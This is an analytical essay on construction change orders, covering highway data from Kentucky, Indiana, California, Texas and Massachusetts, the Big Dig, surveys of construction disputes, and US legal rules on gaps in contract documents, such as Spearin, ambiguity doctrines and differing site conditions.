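| Cause | Projects | Average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item overrun (more of an item than estimated) | 227 | $105,000 | $23.8 million |
| Fuel and asphalt prices | 218 | $82,000 | $17.9 million |
| Enhancement by the owner | 186 | $88,000 | $16.4 million |
| Omission from the contract | 243 | $57,000 | $14.0 million |
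| Ground conditions | 71 | $91,000 | $6.4 million |
| Utilities | 60 | $35,000 | $2.1 million |
| Item underrun (less of an item than estimated) | 165 | −$193,000 | −$31.9 million |

*Change orders and lessons learned* (2012), a later journal article on the same projects, identifies omissions, owner enhancements and item overruns as the leading causes of change orders. It concludes that better planning could have avoided many of them, but not those caused by changes in fuel and asphalt prices.

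The conclusion is plausible, but it is based on a ranking of causes. The researchers did not compare well-planned projects with badly planned ones, so they did not directly measure what planning prevents. How many changes count as avoidable depends on how one judges each of the three leading causes.

Omissions are the most convincing case because, by definition, the contract lacked something that the work needed. They affected 40% of the projects, including 61% of new construction projects and 26% of maintenance projects. A new road takes more describing than the resurfacing of an old one. But omissions made up only 17% of the cost of the eight causes that the researchers classed as engineering issues, which include fuel prices but not underruns.

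It is less clear whether owner enhancements could have been prevented, because Kentucky's code covers both preventable and unpreventable ones. Some may have been things officials already wanted during design and would have mentioned if asked. Others may have followed a change in traffic or in the budget that even a very thorough designer could not have anticipated.

Kentucky saved more on items that ran under the estimate than it spent on items that ran over. Goodrum and colleagues left underruns out of their main comparison because they were looking for changes that cost the state money. Yet an estimate that is too high is as much an error in the documents as one that is too low. Better surveys could have reduced both kinds of error, but they would not have saved the $23.8 million, because the work required those quantities.

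Planning would have avoided 17% of the engineering cost if it could have prevented only the omissions, and 66% if it could also have prevented every overrun and enhancement. The true figure is probably well below 66%.

Preventing an omission could have saved only part of its cost. If a missing stretch of guardrail had been in the drawings from the start, the state would still have paid for it in the original bid. The state could have avoided any extra that the contractor charged for adding the guardrail late, and the cost of disruption and argument, which researchers have estimated from California's paving contracts.

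Goodrum and colleagues quote Missouri's transport director as saying that avoiding every change order would in many cases cost more than the change orders themselves. They consider this debatable, but change orders for errors and omissions in Indiana averaged only $21,000, and a state that kept adding rounds of checking would eventually spend more on each round than it saved by catching errors.

### When one firm designs and builds

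Another way to catch omissions is to involve the builder before the drawings are finished. Under design-build, the owner hires one firm to design and build the project, so the people who know what a crane can reach can tell the designer in time. A study in Washington State found that design-build had no effect on change orders. The Indiana results are more favourable but hard to interpret.

Padhye and colleagues estimated that design-build lowered the chance of having any change order by 30 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 43. The effect is much smaller on contracts that are almost certain to have changes anyway. For a $3 million bridge contract in the rural part of the Seymour district, the study's equation gives a 98.8% chance of at least one change order under the traditional arrangement and 92.5% under design-build. (The study's own worked example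 gives 96% for the design-build contract, which doesn't follow from the equation.)

Design-build had no statistically significant effect on the chance of having ten or more change orders. It is associated with a net cost about $430,000 lower in the model that covers all contracts with changes, but with a cost about $320,000 higher in the model limited to contracts whose changes raised the price. Design-build may help a contract avoid changes altogether without doing much for one that already has problems, but these results are too inconsistent to establish that.

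The comparison also has two weaknesses that more data of the same kind would not fix. State officials choose which projects to build this way, and those projects may be easier or harder than the others. The model adjusts for size, district and type of work, but not for everything an experienced official would notice.

The other weakness is that design-build changes who pays for a mistake. If a firm forgets the power supply for a pump in its own drawings, it normally has to add the supply at its own expense, so the owner never sees a change order even though the drawings had the same gap as before. Counts of RFIs on integrated projects have a similar weakness.

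Design-build doesn't remove gaps in the owner's brief, because a firm that draws its own plans still has to learn from the owner what is needed, such as the number of classrooms in a school. Padhye and colleagues cite research on schools in Puerto Rico for which one contractor handled design, construction and maintenance. Change orders still added about 13%, or $23.8 million, to the cost. Changes in the scope of the work were the main cause, with omissions from the contract documents and unexpected site conditions also significant. The research had no comparison group, so the schools might have done worse under separate contracts.

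### Unforeseen, overlooked or wanted later

Overlooked items are the only cause of change orders that a more careful author could have written down, so the causes need to be regrouped before comparing them with instructions to AI agents. The Indiana records allow an approximate regrouping.

| What happened | Indiana's codes | Change orders | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unforeseen | Changed conditions, except constructability | 4,081 (18%) | $148 million |
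| Overlooked | Errors and omissions | 6,507 (29%) | $139 million |
| Unforeseen or overlooked | Constructability under changed conditions | 5,463 (24%) | $117 million |
| Mostly wanted later | Scope changes | 2,371 (10%) | $109 million |
| Neither clearly | Final quantity adjustments and all other causes | 4,259 (19%) | −$76 million |

On these figures, oversights account for 29% to 53% of the change orders, depending on how many of the constructability orders one includes. Their net cost was $139 million to $256 million, or roughly 1.4% to 2.5% of the contracts' value. The upper end seems closer to the truth, because the constructability orders are much like errors, both in their cost and in the remedies the researchers recommend.

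Whether a ground problem was foreseeable depends partly on how thoroughly the site was investigated. Duvvuru Mohan and colleagues recommended more accurate site investigations, better assessment of rock layers, and a second investigation for projects that had long been shelved. An engineer who drills a borehole every 200 metres can miss a pocket of soft clay that drilling every 50 metres would have found. The owner may still have been sensible to choose the wider spacing, because most of the extra holes would have found nothing. Some of the 18% therefore consists of risks that the state could have discovered but had good reason not to pay to investigate.

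Scope changes are uncertain for a different reason. More than half of their cost, $60 million, came from 739 orders that changed quantities or items, and the code for those orders covers both changes of mind and things the planners overlooked.

Even a clear oversight may not reflect a lack of skill. A designer with another month might have found the missing guardrail without knowing anything more about roads. Goodrum and colleagues list the rush to meet fixed bid dates among the probable causes of change in Kentucky. The U.S. DOT Project Delivery Center of Excellence's *Understanding Construction Change Orders* (2024) treats organisational culture as a source of change orders, alongside the quality of the technical work and financial uncertainty. The reason codes record that the guardrail was missing, but not whether the designer had time to check.

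## What contract changes cost on California paving jobs

Contract changes impose adaptation costs beyond the price of the extra work, such as the costs of disruption, haggling and legal disputes. Indiana's reason codes and Kentucky's averages don't show these costs, but in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated them at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid on California highway paving contracts.

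The three economists inferred this cost from builders' bids, since nobody bills the state for it directly. They reasoned that a builder who expects trouble will bid higher. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the assumptions linking bids to builders' expectations. An earlier draft by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007), based on a smaller sample, explains the method in detail.

### Bidding on estimated quantities

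California's transportation department, Caltrans, buys paving by the unit. Its engineers list the items a job needs, 33 on average, and estimate the quantity of each. Builders bid a price per unit, and the lowest total at the estimated quantities wins. The draft uses this example:

| Item | Estimated quantity | Price per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 25,000 tons | $25 | $625,000 |
| Sidewalk | 10,000 square yards | $9 | $90,000 |
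| Rumble strips | 50 | $5 | $250 |
| Bid | | | $715,250 |

Final quantities almost never match the estimates. If a quantity is off by 25% or more, the two sides negotiate an adjustment, which can raise or lower the payment. After an overrun of 10,000 tons of asphalt, for instance, Caltrans might object to paying another $250,000 and agree to pay $20,000 less than that. Caltrans also pays for extra work outside the original description, such as digging out unstable ground under the road, and deducts money for work that is late or below standard.

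The draft covers 414 contracts from 1999 and 2000, on which 271 contractors submitted 1,938 bids. The average winning bid was $3.2 million, which implies a total of about $1.3 billion. The draft also gives a total of $369.2 million, which is inconsistent with that average. The final price was $155,092 above the winning bid on average. In the table below, the figure for quantities is that difference minus the other payments.

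| Source of the difference | Average per contract |
|---|---|
| Extra work | $207,476 |
| Adjustments | $135,032 |
| Deductions | −$9,715 |
| Quantities above or below the estimates | −$177,701 |
| Final price minus winning bid | $155,092 |

The estimates were too high on balance, as they seem to have been in Indiana, and the resulting savings offset more than half of the additional payments. A few large contracts also strongly affect the averages. One finished $24.1 million below its winning bid, which by itself lowered the average difference by about $58,000.

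### Two ways to bid $715,250

A bidder who spots an error in the estimated quantities can profit from it. Suppose a bidder reads the plans and expects the job to need 5,000 tons more asphalt and 3,000 square yards less sidewalk than the engineers estimated. It raises its asphalt price from $25 to $26.60 a ton and cuts its sidewalk price from $9 to $5 a square yard. Its total bid is still $715,250, so its chance of winning is the same.

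If the bidder is right, Caltrans will pay for 30,000 tons of asphalt and 7,000 square yards of sidewalk. The bidder would have received $813,250 at the original prices and will receive $833,250 at the new ones. (The draft's printed totals are both $500 too high.) The bidder gains the extra $20,000 by noticing two mistakes and not reporting them, much as a bidder can gain by saving a question until after signing.

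The industry calls such a bid unbalanced. In theory, a bidder that cared only about expected profit would skew its prices much further, charging nothing for the sidewalk and rumble strips and $28.61 a ton for the asphalt. Its bid would still total $715,250, but it would collect $858,300.

California's builders did very little of this. Across about 65,000 unit prices, an item that ran 10% over its estimate was priced only about 0.27% higher than it would otherwise have been. At that rate, the bidder in the example would add 14 cents to its asphalt price instead of $1.60.

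Bajari and colleagues attribute this restraint mainly to the bidding rules. Caltrans compares a bid's prices with past bids and published prices, and can reject the bid as irregular if they are badly out of line. About 4% of contracts did not go to the lowest bidder, most often because of unbalanced prices, according to people in the industry. The 25% rule also limits the gain. In the example, the asphalt runs only 20% over, but the sidewalk falls 30% short, so its price would be open to negotiation.

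The risk of rejection is a less convincing explanation for why builders limit their skewing in Massachusetts. *Scaling Auctions as Insurance* (Bolotnyy and Vasserman, 2019) studied bridge maintenance contracts there and found that builders bid higher on items they expected to run over. The state can reject heavily skewed bids but has never done so successfully, even though most bids meet the condition for rejection. Still, few builders bid almost nothing for an item.

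Bolotnyy and Vasserman's explanation is that builders dislike risk. A builder that charges nothing for sidewalk will lose heavily if the job needs more of it than expected. Builders in Massachusetts bid lower on items whose quantities were harder to predict. The same caution may explain some of the restraint in California.

### From bids to hidden costs

The method for finding adaptation costs starts from what a competitive bidder would do if changes were pure profit. Suppose a job will cost $1,000,000 and the builder wants a profit of $30,000, so it bids $1,030,000. If everyone expected Caltrans to pay the winner another $50,000 during the job for no additional work or trouble, competition would push the bid down by the same amount, to $980,000.

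If collecting the $50,000 would cost the builder $50,000 in delays and arguments, the builder would gain nothing from the payment and the bid would stay at $1,030,000. A higher bid implies the builder expects the change to cost more than it brings in. In general, each dollar of additional payment that comes with τ dollars of adaptation costs changes the bid by τ − 1 dollars.

Bajari and colleagues multiplied each bidder's unit prices by the quantities the job actually used, then divided the result by the state's cost estimate for those quantities. This keeps the ordinary cost of laying more asphalt from being counted as an adaptation cost. They then compared the ratio with the payments that came later, controlling for the firm's size and distance from the site.

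Bids rose by $1.57 for each dollar of upward adjustment, so τ − 1 is 1.57 and the adaptation cost, τ, is $2.57 per dollar. In the example, an expected adjustment of $50,000 would bring adaptation costs of $128,500 and raise the bid to $1,108,500. For each dollar Caltrans takes away, the builder has to recover both that dollar and the adaptation cost, so its bid rises by 1 + τ dollars.

| Later payment | Rise in bid per dollar | Implied adaptation cost | Cost in the fuller model |
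|---|---|---|---|
| Upward adjustment | $1.57 | $2.57 | $2.66 |
| Extra work | $0.96 | $1.96 | $2.52 |
| Downward adjustment | $3.71 | $2.71 | $12.07 |
| Deduction | $7.36 | $6.36 | $8.71 |

The fuller model estimates each bidder's chance of winning and tries to correct for imperfect foresight and for costs that the researchers couldn't observe.

The extra-work figures include the ordinary cost of the work, because the state's estimate covers only listed items. If the builder breaks even on extra work, $1 of the $2.52 is ordinary cost and $1.52 is adaptation cost. If the builder earns a 20% profit margin, which industry sources say is the most common, the adaptation cost is $1.72.

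Arguing over a $1 deduction probably doesn't cost nearly $9. More likely, Caltrans makes deductions on jobs that have already gone badly, and the model attributes all the trouble on those jobs to the few dollars deducted. The figure for downward adjustments is even less reliable, because it went from $2.71 to $12.07 between the two models and the adjustments averaged only about $3,100. Caltrans also tends to negotiate these adjustments when a builder has charged a high unit price, so high bids may lead to the adjustments rather than result from them.

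Costs of more than a dollar per dollar of change are still plausible. One of the researchers worked on highway construction as a college student and saw a crew lay asphalt over a 30-year-old concrete road whose cracks were full of latex sealer. When the hot asphalt touched the sealer, it sometimes exploded through the new surface. State engineers wanted labourers to clean out thousands of cracks, mostly with hand tools, while the contractor preferred machines that would remove less of the sealer. Trucks often waited an hour to unload, and the two sides argued at length over the price. All this made the asphalt far more expensive to lay, though the road needed hardly any more of it than before.

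### How much of the winning bid

The 2007 draft estimates that adaptation costs averaged about 10% of the winning bid and totaled at least $189 million across all 414 contracts. Neither figure follows from the fuller model's costs per dollar. Multiplying those costs by the average payments, excluding the ordinary cost of extra work, gives at least $760,000 per contract, or about $314 million in all, which would be 24% of the winning bids. The draft is therefore more useful for its method than for its estimates of the total cost.

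The published range of 7.5% to 14% comes from a larger sample. *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (2022), which reuses the public data, counts 819 contracts and 3,661 bids from 347 firms between 1999 and 2005. On a $3.2 million contract, the range is $240,000 to $450,000. Even the lower end is well above the $155,092 increase in the average price in the draft's sample.

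Change orders alone therefore understate what changes cost. If the method is right, builders raise their bids to cover the trouble they expect, so Caltrans pays for much of it through the winning bid, before approving any change. Even a contract that needs no changes can cost more because builders expected some.

The published study also concludes that markups from market power and private information are much smaller than adaptation costs. In the draft, whether this holds depends on which bids are counted. The median profit was 3.6% of the engineers' estimate for all bids but 11.9% for winning bids, not far below 14.6%, the draft's lower figure for median adaptation costs.

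Better documents could prevent only part of the adaptation cost. In Indiana, oversights accounted for 29% to 53% of changes. If the share were the same in California, and oversights cost as much to adapt to as other changes, they would add about 2% to 7% to the winning bid, but nobody has tested either assumption.

### Difficult jobs and difficult engineers

A difficult job may attract high bids and also need many changes, even if the changes cost little to accommodate. The researchers' first safeguard against this is the state's cost estimate, which accounts for 98.7% of the variation in bids. But winning bids ranged from about $71,000 to $86 million, so an estimate that captured little more than each job's size would also account for most of the variation. As a percentage of the estimates, winning bids had a standard deviation of 18 points, so the estimates could have missed difficulties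 that raised bids substantially.

The second safeguard uses differences between the Caltrans engineers who supervised the jobs. Some engineers approve changes more readily than others. If Caltrans assigns engineers without regard to how hard a job is, these differences will change the payments without changing the job. The engineers' identities accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in payments. Assignments depended mostly on the district, and districts had similar amounts of change. With this correction, the estimated effect of an upward adjustment on bids rose slightly, from $1.57 to $1.72 per dollar.

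The correction helps less than this suggests. With dozens of engineers and only 414 contracts, the engineers' identities will account for some of the variation by chance, which pulls the corrected result towards the uncorrected one. The engineer can also affect costs directly. Bajari and colleagues describe some engineers as harder to work with, and a builder that expected a difficult one might raise its bid even if it expected no changes.

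### Whether builders foresee the changes

In their model, Bajari and colleagues assume that all bidders know the final quantities and later payments in advance, while Caltrans knows only its own estimates. They acknowledge that this is extreme and offer a milder interpretation, in which bidders share the same expectations and are right on average.

Random errors in those expectations would not easily produce the main result. In the simplest case, they shrink the measured effect towards zero, so they could make a one-dollar cut look like a 30-cent cut but would not make it look like an increase. Errors in several kinds of payment at once can have less predictable effects, which is one reason for the fuller model.

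Bajari and colleagues attribute the lack of skewed bids in California to the risk of rejection, but builders who could not predict the quantities would also have skewed their prices very little. The same evidence could count against the assumption that builders foresaw the changes. Evidence from Massachusetts gives that assumption some support, since builders there generally predicted which quantities would rise and which would fall. But predicting that a job will need more asphalt is easier than predicting extra work that isn't on the list.

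An and Tang (2015), in *Identification and Estimation of Auctions with Incomplete Contracts*, dropped the assumption of perfect foresight. In their model, neither side knows the final design when bids are made, but both expect to bargain over it. They analysed 1,293 Caltrans contracts from 1995 to 2000. The parties negotiated payments after the award in 94% of them, and these payments averaged about $172,000 per contract.

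An and Tang estimate that contractors had more bargaining power than the state. In their model, contractors expect to gain from changes and so bid lower, whereas Bajari and colleagues found that contractors expect to lose money on changes and so bid higher. An and Tang's result does not refute the earlier one, because their model allows a change only if it produces a net benefit and always gives the contractor a share of that benefit. It could not have found that contractors lose money on changes. The difference shows how much the answer depends on the researcher's assumptions about bargaining.

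### Evidence from Texas and Massachusetts

Texas sharply reduced its spending on change orders from the mid-2000s. De Silva, Dunne and colleagues (2015) estimate that project changes raised bidders' costs by 4% to 6% before the new policy and by about 1% after it. The earlier figure is substantial, though lower than California's. The drop suggests that a state can avoid much of the cost, but the estimates don't show whether Texas specified its roads better or refused changes that would have improved them.

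In Massachusetts, Bolotnyy and Vasserman simulated what would happen if the state's quantity estimates were always exactly right. The state would save an average of only 0.68%, about $2,000 per contract. The saving is small because, although builders would face less risk and bid lower, knowing the exact quantities would also let them skew their prices more profitably. In a second simulation, builders already predicted the quantities correctly, so only the risk disappeared, and the state saved 13.67%. Unit prices were almost never renegotiated on these contracts, so neither figure includes the haggling that Bajari and colleagues were trying to measure.

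They also simulated paying a fixed amount based on the estimated quantities, regardless of what the job turned out to need. Spending rose by an average of 133%, with a median increase of 85%, because builders charged heavily for the risk that the estimates were wrong. Paying by the unit leaves the state open to unbalanced bids, but on these figures it is much cheaper than making the builder pay for every error in the quantities.

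Competitive bidding may make changes harder to handle. In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) studied a rule that required government agencies to publicise certain contracts. Attracting more bidders lowered the initial price but led to worse overruns and delays. Private owners have more freedom to choose their builders. In earlier research that Bajari and colleagues describe, owners of private buildings in Northern California used open bidding for only 18% of contracts and negotiated 44%, especially the complex ones. Negotiation lets builders point out problems in the plans before work begins and gives them less reason to hold those problems back until later.

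### Boston's Big Dig

Bajari and colleagues' extreme case is the Big Dig, which replaced an old highway through Boston with a tunnel. Citing an investigation by The Boston Globe (2003), they report that 12,000 changes to more than 150 design and construction contracts led to $1.6 billion in cost overruns. That is about $133,000 per change, around seven times the net average in Indiana.

The newspaper traced about $1.1 billion of the overruns to design deficiencies. Of that, $737 million was for labour and materials associated with incomplete designs, and $357 million was due to contractors finding conditions that differed from the drawings. In one case, according to an earlier version of the California study (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2006), the designers had used maps that omitted the Fleet Center, a sports arena, and their drawings showed clear ground for utility lines where it stood.

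The project's managers, a joint venture of Bechtel and Parsons Brinckerhoff, rejected the newspaper's account. In *Big dig globe reply a disservice to the truth*, Bechtel argued that almost every construction project needs change orders that do not result from neglect or mistakes, and that Boston's were partly due to unforeseen obstacles underground. The state's Inspector General disagreed, attributing many overruns to design changes that belonged in the original design (Roads & Bridges, 2003). They disputed whether the problems were unforeseen or overlooked, which Indiana's reason codes do not clearly separate.

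The $1.6 billion includes labour and materials that the state would have had to buy even with perfect drawings, so it is not an estimate of adaptation costs. Nobody has separated those purchases from the cost of delay and dispute. According to the National Academies' review of the project's management, the project's estimated cost rose from $2.6 billion to $8.0 billion in 1982 dollars. The overruns that the newspaper counted would account for less than a third of that increase, even without adjusting them for inflation.

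The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General reviewed 13 of the contracts before approving them, seeking to verify that the project had made a reasonable effort to complete the drawings and specifications before bidding. By December 2003, the combined cost of those 13 contracts had grown by more than $125 million, or nearly 40%.

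## Disputes and the legal rules for gaps in the documents

The consulting firm HKA investigates disputes like Boston's and records their causes. The October 2026 edition of its findings, *Powering through Uncertainty*, covers 2,410 projects in 122 countries. Design failures contributed to disputes on 40.5% of the projects, and scope changes on 33.4%. Claims averaged a third of the budget and two thirds of the planned schedule.

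HKA's data include only projects where its consultants have investigated a claim or dispute. The figures can rank the causes of claims and disputes, but they don't show how common these are across construction. Assuming HKA's cases are typical, design failures would figure in disputes on about 4% of all large projects if one in ten ended in a dispute, and on about 20% if half did. The projects in the data are also unusually large, averaging more than $1 billion each.

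"Design failure" covers more than gaps in the documents. Consulting Point's *HKA releases sixth annual CRUX report on construction claims and disputes* (2023), a summary of an earlier edition, groups late designs with inaccurate and incomplete ones, but a late drawing can be accurate and complete. Late design alone affected 41.7% of the nuclear projects in the 2026 edition that were due to finish in 2020 or later.

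### Whether recent projects are doing better

Across all sectors, projects due to finish in 2020 or later had proportionally smaller claims than older ones. Their claims averaged 48.8% of the schedule and 28.4% of the budget, and incomplete design and scope change were almost ten percentage points less common. HKA takes this as evidence of a general improvement.

Some of the improvement may only reflect how recent the projects are. A project that was due in 2024 and will finish five years late cannot have shown its full delay by October 2026, and the builder may not yet have added up its claims. Delays and claims on a project due in 2014 have had twelve years to emerge. A fairer test would compare old and new projects at the same age, for example by counting only claims made within two years of the planned completion date.

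The fall in HKA's figures since its 2023 edition is another reason for caution. That edition covered 1,800 projects, of which 44.8% had design failures and 38.8% had scope changes. HKA's data are cumulative, according to Consulting.us' *Main drivers of construction claims declining, finds HKA report* (2025). If HKA just added 610 projects to the earlier set, only about 28% of the new projects had design failures and about 17% had scope changes. Better drawings alone are unlikely to explain such a steep fall. The investigations of the newer disputes may be less complete, or HKA may have changed how it classifies causes.

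Unfinished claims can't explain all the changes in the recent figures, because they should lower those figures everywhere, and some figures rose. In Europe, claimed costs rose to 38.1% of budgets on the later projects. In Oceania, schedule overruns lengthened to 60%. On nuclear projects, the sums in dispute reached 122% of contracted budgets. If more claims are still to come, these figures are too low.

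Arcadis, another consulting firm, surveys the North American construction industry each year. In its *Construction Disputes in Motion* (2025), respondents ranked errors and omissions in the contract documents as the most common cause of disputes in 2024. A party's failure to understand or comply with its contract came second, and owner-directed changes came third. The average dispute was worth $60.1 million, up from $43.0 million in 2023, and took 12.5 months to resolve, the shortest in a series that goes back to 2013.

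Very few disputes are close to the $60.1 million average. About 80% of the claims were for $25 million or less, while the largest was for $1.1 billion. In a sample of 100 disputes, that one claim would add $11 million to the average. Arcadis also counts the amount contractors ask for, which can be much more than they eventually receive.

### The sewer at the Brooklyn Navy Yard

What a builder receives for a gap in the documents depends largely on who is legally responsible for it. The basic American rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. The government's plans required him to move part of a six-foot brick sewer that crossed the site, and they specified the new section's location, dimensions and materials. He followed the plans exactly, and the government accepted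 the work.

About a year later, the sewer burst during heavy rain and a high tide, flooding the excavation. The cause was a dam more than five feet high inside a connecting sewer, outside Spearin's work area. No plan showed the dam, and the officials responsible for the contract didn't know about it. They knew the sewers had overflowed before, but nobody had told Spearin.

The Court began with the rule that someone who agrees to do a possible job for a fixed price gets no extra money if it proves harder than expected. But a builder who has to follow the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in them. The government had prescribed the sewer in detail, so it had given an implied warranty, an unwritten guarantee that a sewer built that way would be adequate.

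The contract also required Spearin to examine the site and check the plans. The Court held that these clauses did not cancel the warranty. They did not require him to research the history of the neighbourhood's drains or to judge whether the design would work.

The Court added that if the contract had not told Spearin how to move the sewer, he might have borne the risk that the existing system was inadequate. Later courts distinguish a design specification, which prescribes the materials and method, from a performance specification, which sets a result and leaves the method to the builder. The owner's warranty covers what the owner prescribed, so a longer specification can remove gaps but also makes the owner responsible for more of the design.

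Courts still apply *United States v. Spearin*. In 2025, a federal appeals court quoted its central sentence in a case between the builder Balfour Beatty and the General Services Administration. State law and private contracts can divide the risks differently than federal contracts do.

### A drain with three different gaps

Suppose a federal agency hires a builder at a fixed price to build a clinic whose drain runs under a delivery lane to the sewer. The builder prices the drain as a bare pipe in an ordinary trench, but halfway through the job, the crossing under the lane turns out to cost $40,000 more. Whether the agency or the builder pays the difference depends on what was wrong with the documents.

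In the first version, one drawing shows the pipe encased in concrete under the lane, and the next sheet shows it bare. The Department of Justice's *73. Ambiguities*, a guide to the case law, calls such a contradiction a patent ambiguity, one glaring enough to put a reasonable contractor on notice. The builder had to try to resolve it before bidding. If it never asked, it normally pays the $40,000, even if it honestly overlooked the second sheet.

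The rule discourages bidders from keeping quiet about a contradiction until they have the job, but it can be hard on a builder when the gap concerns a small item. PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO* describes a case in which the builder, Lebolo-Watts, disputed who had to provide some circuit breakers. The breakers were a small part of the job, but an appeals court agreed that the ambiguity was patent. The builder had not asked about it and recovered nothing.

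In the second version, the gap is hidden. Both drawings refer to a specification that requires concrete "under roads". The builder took "roads" to mean public streets, which would exclude the private delivery lane. The agency meant any surface that carries vehicles. Both readings are reasonable, and nothing in the text would have alerted a bidder to the other one.

Courts resolve a latent, or hidden, ambiguity against whoever drafted the words, a rule called *contra proferentem*. The builder should therefore recover the $40,000, as long as its reading was reasonable and it relied on that reading when it set its price. In a decision published by USPS (2020), a builder invoking the rule had to show that the ambiguity was latent or that it had asked about it before bidding.

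The builder's claim would probably rest on the contract's changes clause, which requires the government to adjust the price when a change alters the builder's cost or time. The agency would deny that it changed anything, arguing that the contract always required concrete. But courts recognise constructive changes, in which the government in effect requires extra work without issuing a change order, and it can do this by insisting on a wrong reading of the contract.

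A hidden gap can also be a conflict that only calculation would reveal. On a federal courthouse in Kansas City, the drawings for two curtain walls (outer walls that don't hold up the building) conflicted with the contract's limits on how far the walls could bend. The General Services Administration's contract appeals board (GSBCA) found that neither the builder nor its subcontractor could reasonably have discovered this before bidding. It granted their appeal over a claim for $199,308.04.

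People can easily misjudge afterwards whether a gap was obvious. A conflict between two sheets looks obvious when a lawyer lays them side by side, but the bidder may have seen them 200 sheets apart, with a week to set a price. Builders can't be sure how a judge will see a gap, so it is safer to ask about anything that looks odd. This is one reason they send RFIs whose answers are already in the documents.

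In the third version, the drawings agree on a bare pipe, and a bare pipe would work, but the digger hits an old concrete foundation that nobody knew about. Without a special clause, the builder would usually pay. In *Simpson v. United States* (1899), contractors building a dock ran into quicksand. The U.S. Supreme Court found that their contract did not guarantee the ground conditions, so they bore the cost.

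Federal contracts now shift much of this risk to the government. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.236-2 Differing Site Conditions* (1984), the builder can claim for conditions that differ from those indicated in the contract or that are unusual for that kind of site. The old foundation would be the first kind if the contract's borings showed clear soil along the route. If the contract gave no information about the ground, the builder would have to show that an old foundation was unusual for such a site, which is harder on a city block where three earlier buildings have stood.

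As under the architects' general conditions, the builder must give notice before disturbing what it has found, and here the notice must be in writing. If the builder breaks up the concrete first and writes afterwards, the government loses the chance to inspect the concrete or choose a cheaper route. FAR allows no price adjustment without the notice, though the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract, can extend the deadline. FAR also bars claims made after final payment. The contractors in *Simpson* waited about three years after settling their account to make their claim, so they would have lost under the modern clause too.

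FAR's *36.502 Differing site conditions* requires the clause in fixed-price construction contracts above a set value. The government accepts the risk of unexpected site conditions because builders would otherwise charge for it in advance. According to the legal text *Differing Site Conditions*, the owner avoids paying for problems that never occur and can compare bids made on the same basis. The Massachusetts simulation of fixed payments also supports this reasoning.

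Under these rules, who pays depends on more than who made the mistake. In the first version, the agency's designer drew the contradictory sheets, but the builder pays because it could have prevented the loss by asking a question. The agency pays in the third version, where nobody made a mistake, because that is cheaper than having every bidder insure itself against old foundations.

### Work that nobody wrote down

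The American Institute of Architects' general conditions require the builder to supply what is "reasonably inferable" from the documents, such as screws for the drywall. If those conditions applied to the clinic, the builder would also have to supply and pay for the fitting that joins the drain to the manhole, even if no drawing showed one.

The duty doesn't extend to the concrete encasement merely because concrete would make the drain stronger. The documents call for a working drain, and a bare pipe may be one. If the builder suspects that delivery lorries will crush the bare pipe, it should report the possible design error to the architect, who can choose between concrete, a thicker pipe and a deeper trench.

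An owner can argue that "reasonably inferable" work includes whatever the designer forgot, and a builder can argue that it includes only what the drawings show. The phrase doesn't define how much an experienced builder should know about the building's purpose. The more a contract relies on inference, the more the result depends on who is making the inference. A hospital specialist, for example, might infer a backup power connection that a house builder wouldn't think of.

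### Three hundred questions about a hospital's steel

In the 1990s, Caddell Construction was modernising a veterans' hospital in Memphis and strengthening it against earthquakes. Its steel subcontractor sent about 180 requests for information in the first month and about 300 in all. The subcontractor's witnesses testified that so many questions so early showed that the drawings were faulty. The claim based on 4,000 requests relied on much the same reasoning. Caddell sought $2,782,149.52 on the subcontractor's behalf, but Judge Futey (2007) awarded nothing in *Caddell Construction Co., Inc. v. The United States*.

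The contract required the builder to send an RFI when it found a discrepancy, so sending one could not by itself prove a breach. Another explanation for the early rush is that the subcontractor believed it had to deliver steel in the summer of 1996 and told the firm preparing its detailed drawings to go "full speed ahead". Caddell had not told the subcontractor that the building would need the steel only in 1997. With another year to study the drawings, the same people might have sent their questions gradually and answered some of them themselves.

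Caddell had also slowed the answers. Its site office was not ready, and its staff were working from the project manager's apartment. It held the subcontractor's questions for a week to a month, then sent them on in batches of up to 145. The government answered more than 90% of them within 45 days. A log that recorded only when the subcontractor asked and when it got its answer would have made the designer look much slower than it was.

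The legal test for defective plans is demanding. Plans have to be reasonably accurate, but they "need not be paragons of perfection". A builder has to show that the plans were unworkable, or that their errors, taken together, were abnormal for a project of that size and complexity. In an earlier hospital case that Futey relied on, errors and omissions helped cause 318 days of delay, but the court did not find the specifications defective.

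A court can therefore find that plans with dozens of gaps were not defective. Futey accepted that the Memphis drawings had errors and inconsistencies, but found that the builder and the government could resolve them with minor modifications. He also considered it significant that the subcontractor had not requested change orders over the answers at the time.

Caddell had the burden of proof and did not meet it, so the ruling doesn't establish that the drawings were good, either. Caddell's side had letters that it believed showed the government knew the plans were deficient, but it offered them without a witness who had personal knowledge of them, and the judge excluded them.

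### An unclear answer about a warehouse roof

Metric Construction was more successful, partly because of a single RFI. Metric was building a five-acre warehouse for the Army Corps of Engineers at an air force base in Utah. The Corps designed the steel frame, and Metric chose a metal roof. Steel beams of this kind have a slight upward curve, which flattens under the weight of the building. The drawings listed more than twice the permanent weight the beams would actually carry. The manufacturer relied on that figure, and the beams stayed bowed.

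The roofing subcontractor noticed that the top of the frame looked like a roller coaster and took the Corps' project engineer up in a lift to see it. In RFI 173, Metric then warned that the uneven frame might distort the roof panels, attached the roof manufacturer's tolerances, and asked for guidance before installing the panels.

In a three-sentence reply, the Corps said that beams made to the industry standard should be within the recommended tolerance. It said that where the beams were outside it, Metric might need shims, thin pieces of steel that level a surface. It added that the installer should check on site before putting up the panels.

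The roofer thought he was being told to level out every curve, which he considered unwise and not his job. Metric's president read the first sentence as permission to go ahead if the beams met the standard, which they did. In his deposition, the engineer who wrote the reply appeared to mean that Metric should add shims after installing the roof, if necessary, but at trial he said he had meant before installation. He had not checked the weights on the drawings.

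Metric installed the roof. The panels could not slide freely over the bowed frame as they expanded and contracted with the temperature, so the joints between them tore and leaked. Metric eventually had to put a second roof over the first.

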